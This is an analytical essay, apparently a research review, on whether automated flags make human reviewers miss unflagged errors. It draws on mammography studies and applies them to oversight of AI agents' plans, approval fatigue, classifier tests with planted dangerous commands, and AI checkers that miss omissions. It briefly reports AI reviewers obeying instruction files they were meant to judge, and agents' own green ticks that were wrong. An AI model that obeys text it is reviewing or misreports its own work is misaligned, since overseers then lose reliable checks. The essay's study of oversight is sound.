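Kunar's volunteers asked for all the flags on an image at once. Hupse and colleagues (2013) had readers ask about one spot at a time and compared this with automatic marks. According to Kunar, asking about individual spots was more effective at helping readers detect masses in mammograms. But masses were common in the test set, and readers saw some of the mammograms in more than one session, which can make searching easier. Readers also made limited use of the display.

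Drew and colleagues (2020) tested the idea with rarer targets, asking people to search for a T among Ls when only 10% of displays contained a T. Incorrect flags did less harm, relative to searching with no flags, when people had to click to see them. Drew's group tested automatic and on-demand flags in separate experiments and did not compare them directly. They also awarded points for good performance, which may have encouraged people to request flags more often than Kunar's volunteers did.

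Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman (2020), in *Suspicious minds*, examined more closely how people use such a display. Just over 40 volunteers searched synthetic images with and without it. When they clicked a spot the software had flagged, a coloured circle appeared with a confidence score from 1 to 100. The software flagged 36 of the 40 clusters and an average of two harmless spots per image.

Volunteers found 65.7% of the clusters with the display and 67.3% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 7 percentage points worse with the display to 4 points better. A typical volunteer clicked on only 15 of the 36 flagged clusters, which suggests why the display didn't help more. People have to notice something before they can ask about it, so this kind of display can help reviewers judge what they have already seen but can't point them to what they have overlooked.

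It may also make the absence of a flag more persuasive. A typical volunteer clicked on more than 100 unflagged spots and marked only about 1% of them as clusters. Most of these spots were harmless, so the reassurance was usually correct. But a volunteer who noticed and clicked on one of the four unflagged clusters would get the same reassurance. The published results don't report those four clusters separately, so it's unclear how often this happened.

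Radiologists may benefit more from these displays because they know where cancers tend to appear and which areas are worth clicking on. Rodríguez-Ruiz, Krupinski and colleagues tested a commercial AI system of this type in *Detection of Breast Cancer with Mammography*. Du-Crow and colleagues report that radiologists' accuracy rose from 83% to 86% and that they did not call back more women. Like most overall figures, the accuracy figure combines cancers that the AI flagged with those it missed.

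### Warning people about the flags

Adding a warning takes very little effort. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, ran three experiments in which volunteers searched mammograms with a concurrent display. Each experiment had 40 people, half of whom read a warning about the flags and half a recommendation.

The mild warning said that the flags were likely to make people miss a cancer if used incorrectly. It had no significant effect on misses or false alarms. The strong version said that relying on the flags can lead people to search poorly, and that the flags are often wrong. It ended, "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them."

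| Strong warning, compared with recommendation | Cancer in 50% of images | Cancer in 10% of images |
|---|---|---|
| Misses, correct box | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Misses, box in the wrong place | Fewer | No significant difference |
| Misses, no box | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| False alarms, false box | Fewer | Fewer |

The evidence for the only reduction in misses is weak (p = 0.04), and the reduction disappeared when cancers were rarer. The reduction in false alarms is more convincing because it appeared in both experiments.

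Even these effects may not come from the warning. There was no neutral group, and the other volunteers read that the flags had accurately predicted where cancers were and that they should use the flags. That recommendation may have made them rely on the flags more, rather than the warning making its readers rely on them less. There is also little evidence that the warning made people search longer. In the experiment with common cancers, people who read it took an average of 1.6 seconds per image, compared with 1.7 for the others.

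The volunteers didn't obey the instruction to ignore the boxes, since they still missed fewer cancers when a box was correct. Kunar and Watson take this as a sign that people can't easily ignore such conspicuous marks. This is partly fortunate, because people who fully obeyed the warning would also lose the benefit of correct boxes, and the software would be useless.

Warning people that flags are often wrong gives them a reason to doubt a box, but less reason to doubt that an image without a box is clear. When 10% of images contained a cancer, only about 3% of the images without a box did (20 of 695). A volunteer who learned this from experience would have good reason to search those images quickly, regardless of the instructions.

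Telling reviewers which kinds of errors the checker tends to miss might work better. An engineer who knows that the checker can't detect breaches of a records law knows to look for them in the unflagged steps. The warnings in these experiments didn't identify the kinds of cancer the software tended to miss, and there was no such pattern to report, because the researchers had placed the boxes themselves.

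### Graded marks

An ordinary flag shows that a step's suspicion score passed a cutoff, but not the score itself. If a checker flags every step that scores above 50 out of 100, a step that scores 49 looks the same as one that scores 2. Graded marks show some of that information, for example by using a brighter colour for a higher score.

The database plan shows what this could add. Suppose the checker gives a bright flag to the steps it flagged before. It now also puts a pale flag on steps that fell just short, which include 15% of all faulty steps and 20% of all sound ones:

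| | Faulty steps | Sound steps | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright flag | 1.6 | 3.8 | 30% |
| Pale flag | 0.3 | 7.6 | 4% |
| No flag | 0.1 | 26.6 | 0.4% |

Three-quarters of the faults that used to be unflagged now have a pale flag, and the engineer can cover them by reading about eight steps instead of 35. However, the steps that remain unflagged now look even safer, so the engineer has less reason to read them. Grading also doesn't help with faults that the checker can't detect.

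Some experimental evidence supports graded marks. Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe had volunteers look for clusters of dots of a particular colour. As Du-Crow and colleagues describe the experiment, volunteers found more targets when the colour of an outline showed the probability of a target than when marks were all-or-nothing. The outlines appeared around both targets and harmless clusters, so even a low-probability outline could lead people to a target that an all-or-nothing system would have left unmarked.

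In *Suspicious minds*, volunteers were more likely to accept a flag with a higher confidence score, whether or not it was correct. Some mammography software uses larger marks for stronger evidence, and Gilbert and colleagues found that readers were more likely to call back healthy women when the marks were larger. The size of the marks may not have been the reason, because the features that produced a large mark may have looked suspicious to readers anyway.

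A confidence score helps most if it is high for errors that people would otherwise miss. In *Suspicious minds*, the researchers gave each real cluster a higher score the more often earlier volunteers had found it unaided. The real clusters that people most needed help finding therefore got the lowest scores. Real software could have the same problem if the errors that are hard for people to find are also hard for it to detect.

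Software can also score a whole case. In a second experiment, Du-Crow and colleagues gave 43 volunteers the on-demand display with and without an overall score from 1 to 10 for each image. Of the 40 images with a cluster, 28 scored 10. The 60 images without a cluster were spread evenly over all ten scores. An image that scored 10 therefore had an 82% chance of containing a cluster, compared with 14% for an image that scored 7 or less.

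Volunteers spent more time on images with high scores and less on those with low scores. They also reported clusters more readily on images that scored above 7, making at least a third more false alarms. They found only slightly more clusters overall (67.1% against 64.1%), a difference that could be due to chance. Only seven clusters were in images that scored 7 or less, too few to show whether low scores made people miss more of them.

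### Replacing the mark with a message

A box on an image might cause misses by drawing the eye to the wrong place. If so, a message next to the image should do less harm, because it doesn't mark a location. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested this in four experiments with 152 volunteers in total. Each person saw 300 mammograms, 30 of which showed cancer. The software gave a positive message for 20 of the 30 images with cancer and 90 of the 270 without.

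| Experiment | Positive message | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Cancer Present" | No message |
| 2 | "Cancer Likely" | No message |
| 3 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| 4 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

Moving the flag off the image did not remove over-reliance. Across the four experiments, volunteers missed more cancers when the software failed to give a positive message, and raised more false alarms when it gave one wrongly. The criterion differed sharply between the two kinds of image, but the overall difference in d′ was not significant. So people were mainly less willing to report a cancer without a positive message, rather than worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue. A badly placed box may still do extra harm by drawing attention away, but Patterson and Kunar did not compare messages with boxes.

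People missed more cancers when every image had a message than when only the suspicious ones did. The extra "Cancer Absent" messages added no information, because in all four experiments 10 of the 190 images without a positive message had a cancer, whether or not they were labelled. The explicit reassurance seems to have been more persuasive than the absence of a message. This is a reason not to put a green tick or a "no problems found" label on unflagged items, at least unless the software is much better at clearing items than at flagging them.

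The first version produced the fewest misses overall, with no significant difference in false alarms, and Patterson and Kunar recommend it for clinical testing. The case for firm wording is weaker than the case for showing no message on unflagged images. "Cancer Present" led to higher d′ than "Cancer Likely", but it also widened the gap in misses between images with and without a positive message. In the second experiment, people missed more cancers with a positive message than without one. The researchers can't explain this result, and it affects any comparison between the two wordings. Different people took part in each experiment, and none searched without the software, so the results show which version did best but not whether any version was better than unaided search.

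### Reserving time for unflagged items

The remedies so far are meant to change how people search while the flags are available. A more direct approach is to make searching unflagged items a separate task with its own allotted time. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* simulates a version of this for staff who check food-assistance cases before a state pays the benefits. An AI system flags possible errors, and a statistical model ranks the cases by risk. Reviewers check all the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search cases without flags, but they never search the rest of a flagged case.

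The main assumptions are:

- The AI flags 80% of the errors that leave a trace in the case documents and none of the others, such as income that the applicant never reported.
- Four out of five flags point to a real error.
- Checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time.
- Searching one part of an unflagged case, such as earned income, takes ten minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting all the errors in that part.

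From October 2027, states will have to pay part of the cost of benefits if their payment errors reach 6% of the total. In the simulation, 27 jurisdictions (26 states and Washington, DC) started at or above 6%. Checking flags alone brought 19 below 6%, and adding the search of unflagged cases raised this to 26. Searching the riskiest cases without any flags brought 25 below 6%, but typically cost about seven times as much as the combined approach.

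Washington, DC, narrowly missed the target, partly because reviewers never looked for other errors in cases that had a flag. Under an alternative procedure, in which reviewers also searched the unflagged parts of those cases, all 27 jurisdictions reached the target, although most needed more reviewing time. The extra search makes most sense for a company where a second error would have serious consequences.

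The simulation shows that searching some unflagged cases can be worthwhile, but its assumptions largely determine which work comes first. A five-minute flag check with a 64% chance of correcting an error (80% of 80%) takes about eight minutes per correction. An ordinary search would take 20 minutes per correction even if every part of every case contained an error. Reviewers should therefore nearly always check the flags first, unless the unflagged errors involve much more money.

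Two other assumptions probably make the search of unflagged cases look too effective. First, the study assumes that reviewers have the same 50% chance of correcting an error whether or not it leaves a trace in the documents. Reviewers seem unlikely to find unreported income that often in ten minutes if the documents give no sign of it. Second, the study assumes that reviewers search a case the AI has cleared as well as one that no software has examined, which leaves out over-reliance on the AI. The study tests higher success rates for ordinary searches, but not lower ones. If over-reliance cut the success rate from 50% to 35%, each correction in an unflagged case would take about 43% longer.

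A company can use the reserved time better by spending it on errors that the checker can't detect. In the database plan, an engineer who reads unflagged steps at random needs nearly six hours to find each fault. Suppose, as before, that 1% of steps unlawfully delete records, and that only four of the 40 steps delete anything. Those four steps then contain an average of 0.4 unlawful deletions per plan. The engineer can read all four in eight minutes. If she notices half of the unlawful deletions, she will find one for every 40 minutes of reading.

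This approach only works for types of fault that someone has thought of, so the company could spend part of the reserved time on a random sample of the other unflagged steps. The engineer would find fewer faults per hour in this sample, but it could reveal kinds of fault that nobody knew the checker was missing. It would also provide data for an elusion test.

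## Marking risky steps in AI-generated plans

An AI agent can write a plan and then carry it out by running commands, editing files or using a web browser. Its supervisor can review the plan before work starts, each action as it comes up, or the finished result. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, who reviewed at all three stages and also set limits for the agent in advance. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, much as mammography readers took an unmarked X-ray as a sign of health.

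### How agent products ask for approval

Microsoft's Magentic-UI lists its planned steps and lets the user edit them before it acts, according to *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). The user can take over the browser at any point, and the agent must ask for approval before an irreversible action, such as paying for museum tickets. This request works as a flag, but it appears only when the agent reaches the action, perhaps long after the user approved the plan.

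Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The type of action triggers a request, rather than a suspected error, so most requests concern safe, routine commands. Users approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026.

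Careful reviewers would approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Planting dangerous commands is a better test. The website Hyrax reports the results of one such test by Anthropic, in which 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) caught the dangerous command. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier, a program that judges each action automatically, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

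This is a strong argument for automated checking, and Anthropic has made the classifier the default for several types of subscription. But the test measured people and the classifier separately, so it doesn't show how well people find the classifier's misses when they can see what it has flagged. The classifier missed 116 commands. If people caught 13.6% of those too, manual review would stop about 16 more. They would probably catch fewer, since commands the classifier misses may also look harmless to people.

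People seem to take more care over whole plans than over individual requests. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users must have rejected some of those plans because they preferred a different approach, not because they found a fault. Even so, a plan may be a better place to ask for human judgment than a request that follows dozens of others.

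Other tests of the classifier have given different miss rates. The newsletter Resilient Cyber cites earlier figures from Anthropic, in which the classifier missed 17% of "overeager" actions and wrongly flagged 0.4% of ordinary ones. An outside test on deliberately ambiguous cases found a much higher miss rate, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

If one action in 1,000 were overeager, then even at Anthropic's own rates, about 17% of flagged actions would be overeager, compared with about one in 6,000 unflagged actions. Reviewers would struggle to stay alert while checking the unflagged actions because so few would be overeager.

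According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the classifier may let a risky action through when the user's intent is ambiguous or when the classifier has too little information about the user's systems. Both problems could arise in the database plan, since "inactive customers" can have several meanings and the checker may not have information about whether the company already makes nightly backups.

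### What people miss when they review an agent's work

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is one of the largest user studies of agent plans. In it, 248 people supervised an agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The agent used GPT-3.5, now an old model. Three of its plans were correct and three were flawed, and none had any steps flagged. Half of the participants could edit the plans. The researchers asked all participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

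Most people trusted the flawed plans. These are the results for the 127 participants who could not edit them, with the success rate when the agent then worked without supervision:

| Flawed plan | Distrusted the plan | Agent succeeded anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 16% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | 16% | 78% |
| Television repair | 6% | 44% |

He et al. count trust in any flawed plan as a mistake. That seems harsh for the credit card plan, which usually worked. The currency plan is a clearer case. It put the user's two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it skipped a transaction every time. A tutorial had explained this rule, yet five out of six people trusted the plan. After seeing it carried out, nearly half distrusted the result.

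Editing did not reliably improve the plans. Participants who could edit raised the currency plan's average quality from 2.0 to about 2.3 on a five-point scale, but they lowered the three correct plans from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Unlike a mammography reader, who doesn't change the X-ray, an engineer who misjudges a sound step can introduce a new fault. False flags might encourage such edits, but this study didn't include flags.

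Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied errors that automated checks had missed in *Looks Fine to Me*. Thirty-six programmers each used a coding agent for six short tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect but passed the checks. The researchers had told the programmers that the checks covered only basic functions.

The programmers fixed 28 of these 71 defects (39%; one result was missing). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 cases they went beyond the checks, for example by running the code again, but they produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35 cases, and in five of those they didn't recognise it.

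In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. So a reviewer can spend time on unflagged material without testing the faulty assumption.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a more elaborate display. Twelve people each judged eight answers that an agent had found on the web, half of them wrong. For four answers, they saw the usual record of the agent's steps. For the other four, they also saw a list of requirements, each with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and a list of the agent's assumptions. The ticks were based on the agent's own account of its work, so some were wrong.

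| | Usual record | With requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments that were correct | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the second row are not in the paper, but they follow from its published averages. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. The new display helped people find errors faster but not find more of them, and it made them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. The researchers suspect that the green ticks were responsible. "Cancer Absent" messages had a similar drawback in the mammogram experiments.

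None of these studies measures how flags affect the detection of unflagged errors in plans. He and colleagues used no flags. Dissanayake and colleagues counted the errors that passed the checks but had no group that worked without them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had a comparison group but did not separate marked errors from unmarked ones.

### What AI checkers leave unmarked

Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, examined reviews of instruction files, which tell coding agents how to behave in a particular project. Like a plan, an instruction file is ordinary prose that a machine acts on, and no standard test can show whether it is right. The researchers collected 1,912 valid concerns that human reviewers had raised about changes to these files. They then had three AI reviewers examine the same changes, with access to the whole project. (The Codex in the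 table is OpenAI's current coding agent, not the older model in the highlighting experiment.)

| Concern | Number | OpenCode | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All concerns | 1,912 | 3.9% | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| Something is missing | 648 | 4.2% | 3.4% | 0.8% |
| A command or link doesn't work | 134 | 4.5% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| The rule should not exist | 98 | 5.1% | 5.1% | 1.0% |
| The file mentions something invented | 38 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

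Together, the three found 6.9% of the concerns. A checker this weak would leave nearly every fault in a plan unflagged.

These figures may understate how well the tools perform, for several reasons. The scoring counted only concerns that people had already raised, so an AI reviewer got no credit for finding a new problem. A second human reviewer might have raised well under 100% of these concerns, but the study didn't test this. Nearly a third of Codex's reviews were very short dismissals. AI reviewers also do much better on ordinary code. Yang and colleagues cite a code benchmark in which single tools found 20% to 32% of the issues. A database plan falls somewhere between code and prose.

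In real projects, 24.6% of human comments on instruction files pointed out something missing, compared with 5.4% of AI comments. But the AI reviewers almost never found problems of any kind, and they found missing content about as often as other problems, so the table isn't evidence that they are especially bad at noticing omissions.

Better evidence comes from medicine, where AI systems write notes from recorded consultations and a second AI system, called a judge, checks them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on pairs of notes that differed by one error. The flawed note either left out a fact or contained an added or altered one. Across eight designs, judges scored the flawed note below the correct one in 79% to 94% of pairs with an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% of pairs with an omission, where guessing would give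 50%.

People may not share AI checkers' weakness at catching omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a separate study with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. If engineers resemble those physicians, human reviewers add the most to an AI checker by catching missing steps, and flags would do the most harm if they made reviewers overlook those steps.

Rewording the judge's instructions helped little. It worked better to have the judge first list the facts in the consultation and then check whether each one appeared in the note. The most sensitive version flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of complete ones, so the absence of a flag still means little. If an engineer thinks there is a 30% chance that a plan lacks a safeguard, and a checker with these flag rates finds nothing, Bayes' rule lowers that chance only to 22%.

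Adding more checkers has limited benefit because they tend to miss the same errors. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in research papers and had six AI models from different developers look for them. The best model found 71.6% of the errors, and the six together found 83.3%. If their misses had been unrelated, all six would have missed fewer than 1% of the errors, but they all missed about 17%. All six used the same instructions, which may explain part of the overlap. Some errors were probably also hard for any reader to find.

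### Why plans are harder to flag than images

Steps in a plan depend on one another, unlike spots on an X-ray, which are suspicious or harmless regardless of the order in which the reader looks at them. For example, a command that deletes every customer on a list is correct if the list is correct, so an engineer can't judge the command without finding the step that made the list.

Steps that are safe on their own can also combine into a harmful plan. Suppose that step 14 copies customer records to a test server and step 22 gives an outside supplier access to that server. Either step could be fine alone, but together they expose customer data. A checker that scores steps one at a time will miss this kind of fault, and a 40-step plan has 780 pairs of steps where one could occur. If a checker detects the problem but flags only step 22, the engineer may see a routine grant of access and dismiss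 the flag.

A missing step can't appear in a random sample, and a checker can't flag it directly. The checker can attach a warning to a nearby step or to the whole plan, but only if it notices the omission. Judging by the medical notes, AI checkers often miss omissions. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin's studies wanted to know what the agent had looked for and not found. One reported being able to check individual facts but not whether the search had been complete.

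The planner and the checker may share blind spots. If the same model does both jobs, it may misread the request the same way twice. Yang and colleagues found that their AI reviewers loaded each instruction file as instructions to themselves and, in several cases, obeyed the rules they were supposed to judge. A checker that reads the planner's reasons for each step might be swayed in a similar way.

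The results from the six models suggest that using a different model removes only some of this overlap. Two unrelated models will both miss a breach of the company's records policy if neither has seen the policy. Giving the checker information that the planner lacked may therefore help more.

### Two faults and one flag in the database plan

Suppose the company wants to move its customers to a new database and delete anyone who hasn't ordered anything for seven years. The AI system's plan includes these two steps:

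- Step 9 makes a list of inactive customers. It selects everyone who opened an account more than seven years ago, when it should use the date of each customer's last order.
- Step 27 permanently deletes everyone on that list. The checker flags this step with the label "Permanent deletion".

The plan has no backup step, and its date filter is wrong but unflagged. Its only flag is on a command that is correct.

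The engineer goes to step 27 first. The company asked for a deletion, the command is valid, and it deletes only the records of customers on the list, so the engineer approves it. Step 35 then compares the number of deleted records with the length of the list, and the two match because both depend on the same wrong filter. The company has now lost its most loyal customers' records and can't restore them.

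By the definitions used for X-rays, this flag is misplaced. But it can help an engineer find both faults, whereas a false mark on healthy tissue doesn't help a reader find a cancer elsewhere. An engineer who asks where the list came from will reach step 9, and one who asks whether the deletion can be undone will notice that there is no backup. A flag on a harmless step in a plan could therefore make people either better or worse at finding unflagged errors.

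The effect may depend on the label's wording. "Permanent deletion" prompts the engineer to check that the company wants a deletion, while "Deletes the customers selected in step 9" prompts a check of the filter that selects them. A preview of the number of records might be better still, since an engineer who expects to delete a tenth of the customers would be alarmed if the preview showed half.

These two faults also do more harm together than separately. With a backup, the company could restore customers that it deleted by mistake. It loses them for good only if the engineer misses both faults. The table uses invented detection rates and assumes that noticing one fault doesn't affect the chance of noticing the other:

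| | Notices the wrong filter | Notices the missing backup | Misses both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Flag narrows the search | 40% | 30% | 42% |
| Flag makes the engineer think about undoing the deletion | 40% | 70% | 18% |

In the second row, the flag lowers each detection rate by 10 points and raises the chance of permanent loss by 12 points. In the third row, the engineer is still worse at finding the wrong filter, but the plan is safer than with no flags. In this case, a company that measured only how often engineers found the wrong filter would mistakenly conclude that the flag had made the plan more dangerous.

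### When a plan is too long to read

The worry about unflagged errors assumes that the engineer would otherwise have found some of them. In a long plan, that may not be true. Suppose an engineer has one hour for a plan of 400 steps, with the same share of faulty steps and the same reading times as in the 40-step example:

| | What the engineer covers in an hour | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 30 of 400 steps | 4% |
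| Checker flags 80% of faulty steps, 10% of sound ones | 12 of 54 flags | 16% |
| Checker flags 80% of faulty steps, 1% of sound ones | 12 of 20 flags | 44% |

Without flags, the engineer finds only 4% of the faults, so flags can lower the detection rate for unflagged faults by at most 4 percentage points. They could raise the rate for flagged faults by far more. The result holds even if the engineer has more time. Reading all 400 steps would take more than 13 hours and reveal half of the faults, while checking all 54 flags in the middle row would take four and a half hours and reveal 72%.

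False flags matter much more in this long plan than in a short one. Cutting them from 10% to 1% of sound steps nearly triples the number of faults the engineer finds, because checking harmless steps no longer uses up the available time.

Summaries, the main alternative to flags, can also lead reviewers to miss errors. In an earlier experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's work and 65% when they saw a list of requirements. The two displays came with different questions, which may explain part of the gap. But people who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows the process while hiding mistakes in individual steps.

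For very long plans, flags are probably better than no flags, even if they make people less attentive to everything else. The exceptions are missing steps and harmful combinations of steps, which a step-by-step checker can't flag. The engineer needs a separate way to look for those, but it need not take longer for a long plan. For example, if the engineer can search the text, checking whether the plan includes a backup takes about as long for 400 steps as for 40.

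### Design choices and how far anyone has tested them

| Design choice | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First reading without flags | Inferred from other tasks | Mammogram searches by volunteers |
| Stating which faults the checker can't detect | Untested | General warnings had little effect |
| Separate question about missing steps | Inferred for AI checkers, untested for people | AI judges of medical notes |
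| Blind checks of unflagged steps | Inferred from other tasks | Validation in legal discovery |
| Planted faults | Tested with agents' actions, inferred for plans | Anthropic's test with dangerous commands |

In the mammogram experiments, a first look without flags reduced misses when a flag was in the wrong place but made no clear difference when there was no flag. Most long plans will have a flag somewhere, so they may be more like the first case. But the volunteers spent about a second on each first look, while reading 40 steps without flags takes 80 minutes, so a company might reserve the unaided reading for plans that include something irreversible. The engineer should write down any objections before the flags appear, and the flags should only be able to add to that list.

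A statement about what the checker can't detect should be specific. Dissanayake's participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, and they still missed most of the defects that the checks let through. The study had no comparison group without this notice, so the notice may have helped somewhat. For the database plan, a more useful statement might be "This checker does not account for your records policy and cannot detect whether a backup exists," which gives the engineer two specific things to check. The statement should appear next to the plan, since few people will remember it from a product announcement.

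For missing steps, the experiments with medical notes suggest that "Is anything missing?" is a poor question to put to an AI checker. Fox and colleagues attribute about a third of the improvement to giving the judge a list of specific facts, and the rest to making it decide on each one separately. A company could do the same with a list of safeguards:

- Does a step make a backup before the first deletion?
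- Does a step test that the backup can be restored?
- Does the plan say how to reverse the migration if it fails?
- Does a step remove any temporary access that the plan grants?

The medical judges could take their list from the recorded consultation, but a request to migrate a database may never mention backups, so the company has to draw its list from past incidents and its own rules. People may benefit from the same questions, but nobody has tested this with plans. The list could do harm if engineers treat it as complete. Developers seem to have treated ChatGPT's review that way when they commented mostly on the lines it had mentioned. As a precaution, the engineer could first read only the request and write down the steps a safe plan would need, then compare those steps with the plan.

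Blind checks need some adapting for plans. In legal discovery, an expert can judge each document separately, but an engineer who saw only step 9 would have no reason to object to it, because the filter is wrong only in relation to the request. A better check is to have a second engineer review a random share of whole plans with the flags hidden. This takes longer than sampling steps, but it can reveal missing steps and harmful combinations. It also gives the company a baseline for review without flags, which sampling only the unflagged steps would not.

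Planting faults is the best established of these methods, at least for measuring how much people miss. Anthropic's test shows that a company can plant faults in an agent's approval requests. A company that plants them in plans would also have to make sure that the agent never carried out the altered plans.

It is much less clear whether planted faults keep reviewers alert. In Dissanayake's experiment, programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had visibly failed its checks, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the silent defect. This suggests that a visible failure makes people more careful only briefly. However, the second figure comes from six people, and overall, programmers did about as well on silent defects after a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%).

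### An experiment to measure the effect

To test how flags affect the faults that reviewers miss, an experiment needs engineers to review the same plans with and without flags. The plans also need to contain enough unflagged faults to measure how often engineers miss them.

1. Prepare 48 plans of 40 steps, based on real requests. Leave 12 of them without faults. Put two faults in each of the other 36, one that a real checker flags and one that it misses.
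2. Use four kinds of unflagged fault, with nine plans for each: a faulty step unrelated to any flagged step, a faulty step on which a flagged step depends, two safe steps that are harmful together, and a missing step.
3. Run the checker once and save its flags, including the false ones, so that everyone who sees flags sees the same ones.
4. Recruit 192 engineers. Tell them how often the checker is right, and let them practise on other plans with feedback.
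5. Give each engineer eight plans, six of them with faults, and up to an hour for each. Show the flags from the start on four plans and hide them on the other four. Assign the plans at random, so that each one appears equally often with and without flags.
6. Ask for a list of objections, with the step and the reason for each, and then a decision on whether to run the plan.

The main result would be the share of unflagged faults that engineers find with flags, minus the share they find without flags. Each condition would produce 576 judgments of an unflagged fault. The experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point drop if engineers find half of these faults without flags, and if similarities between judgments of the same plan or by the same person reduce the effective sample size to about two-thirds of 576. For each of the four kinds of fault separately, it could reliably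 detect only differences of about 20 points or more.

The scorers should not know whether an engineer saw flags, and they should count a fault as found only if the engineer gives the right reason. For example, objecting to step 27 because the list includes active customers counts as finding the wrong filter, even if the engineer never mentions step 9, but objecting because deletions are risky does not. For a missing step, the engineer has to name the missing safeguard, and for a harmful combination, the engineer has to name both steps.

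The researchers should also report how many flagged faults and how many faults in total the engineers find, so that readers can weigh any loss on unflagged faults against any gain on flagged ones. Counting objections to sound steps would show whether flags change engineers' willingness to object. Recording how long each step was on the screen would help distinguish engineers who skipped step 9 from those who read it and accepted it.

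The weakest point of this design is the checker's coverage, which is at most 50% because each faulty plan has one flagged fault and one unflagged fault. In Moher's letter searches, people relied more on circles that were usually right, so the experiment would probably understate the harm from a better checker. With 80% coverage and an average of two faults per plan, the researchers would need about 1,440 reviews per condition, instead of 768, to collect the same number of judgments. They could start with the smaller experiment and run the larger one if the results were unclear.

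If flags turned out to make engineers miss more errors, researchers could use the same plans to test remedies. One group would see the flags from the start, a second would see them only after a first reading, and a third would see them from the start but also answer the questions about missing safeguards. All three groups should have the same total time. Otherwise, a remedy might appear to work only because it gave people longer to read the plan.
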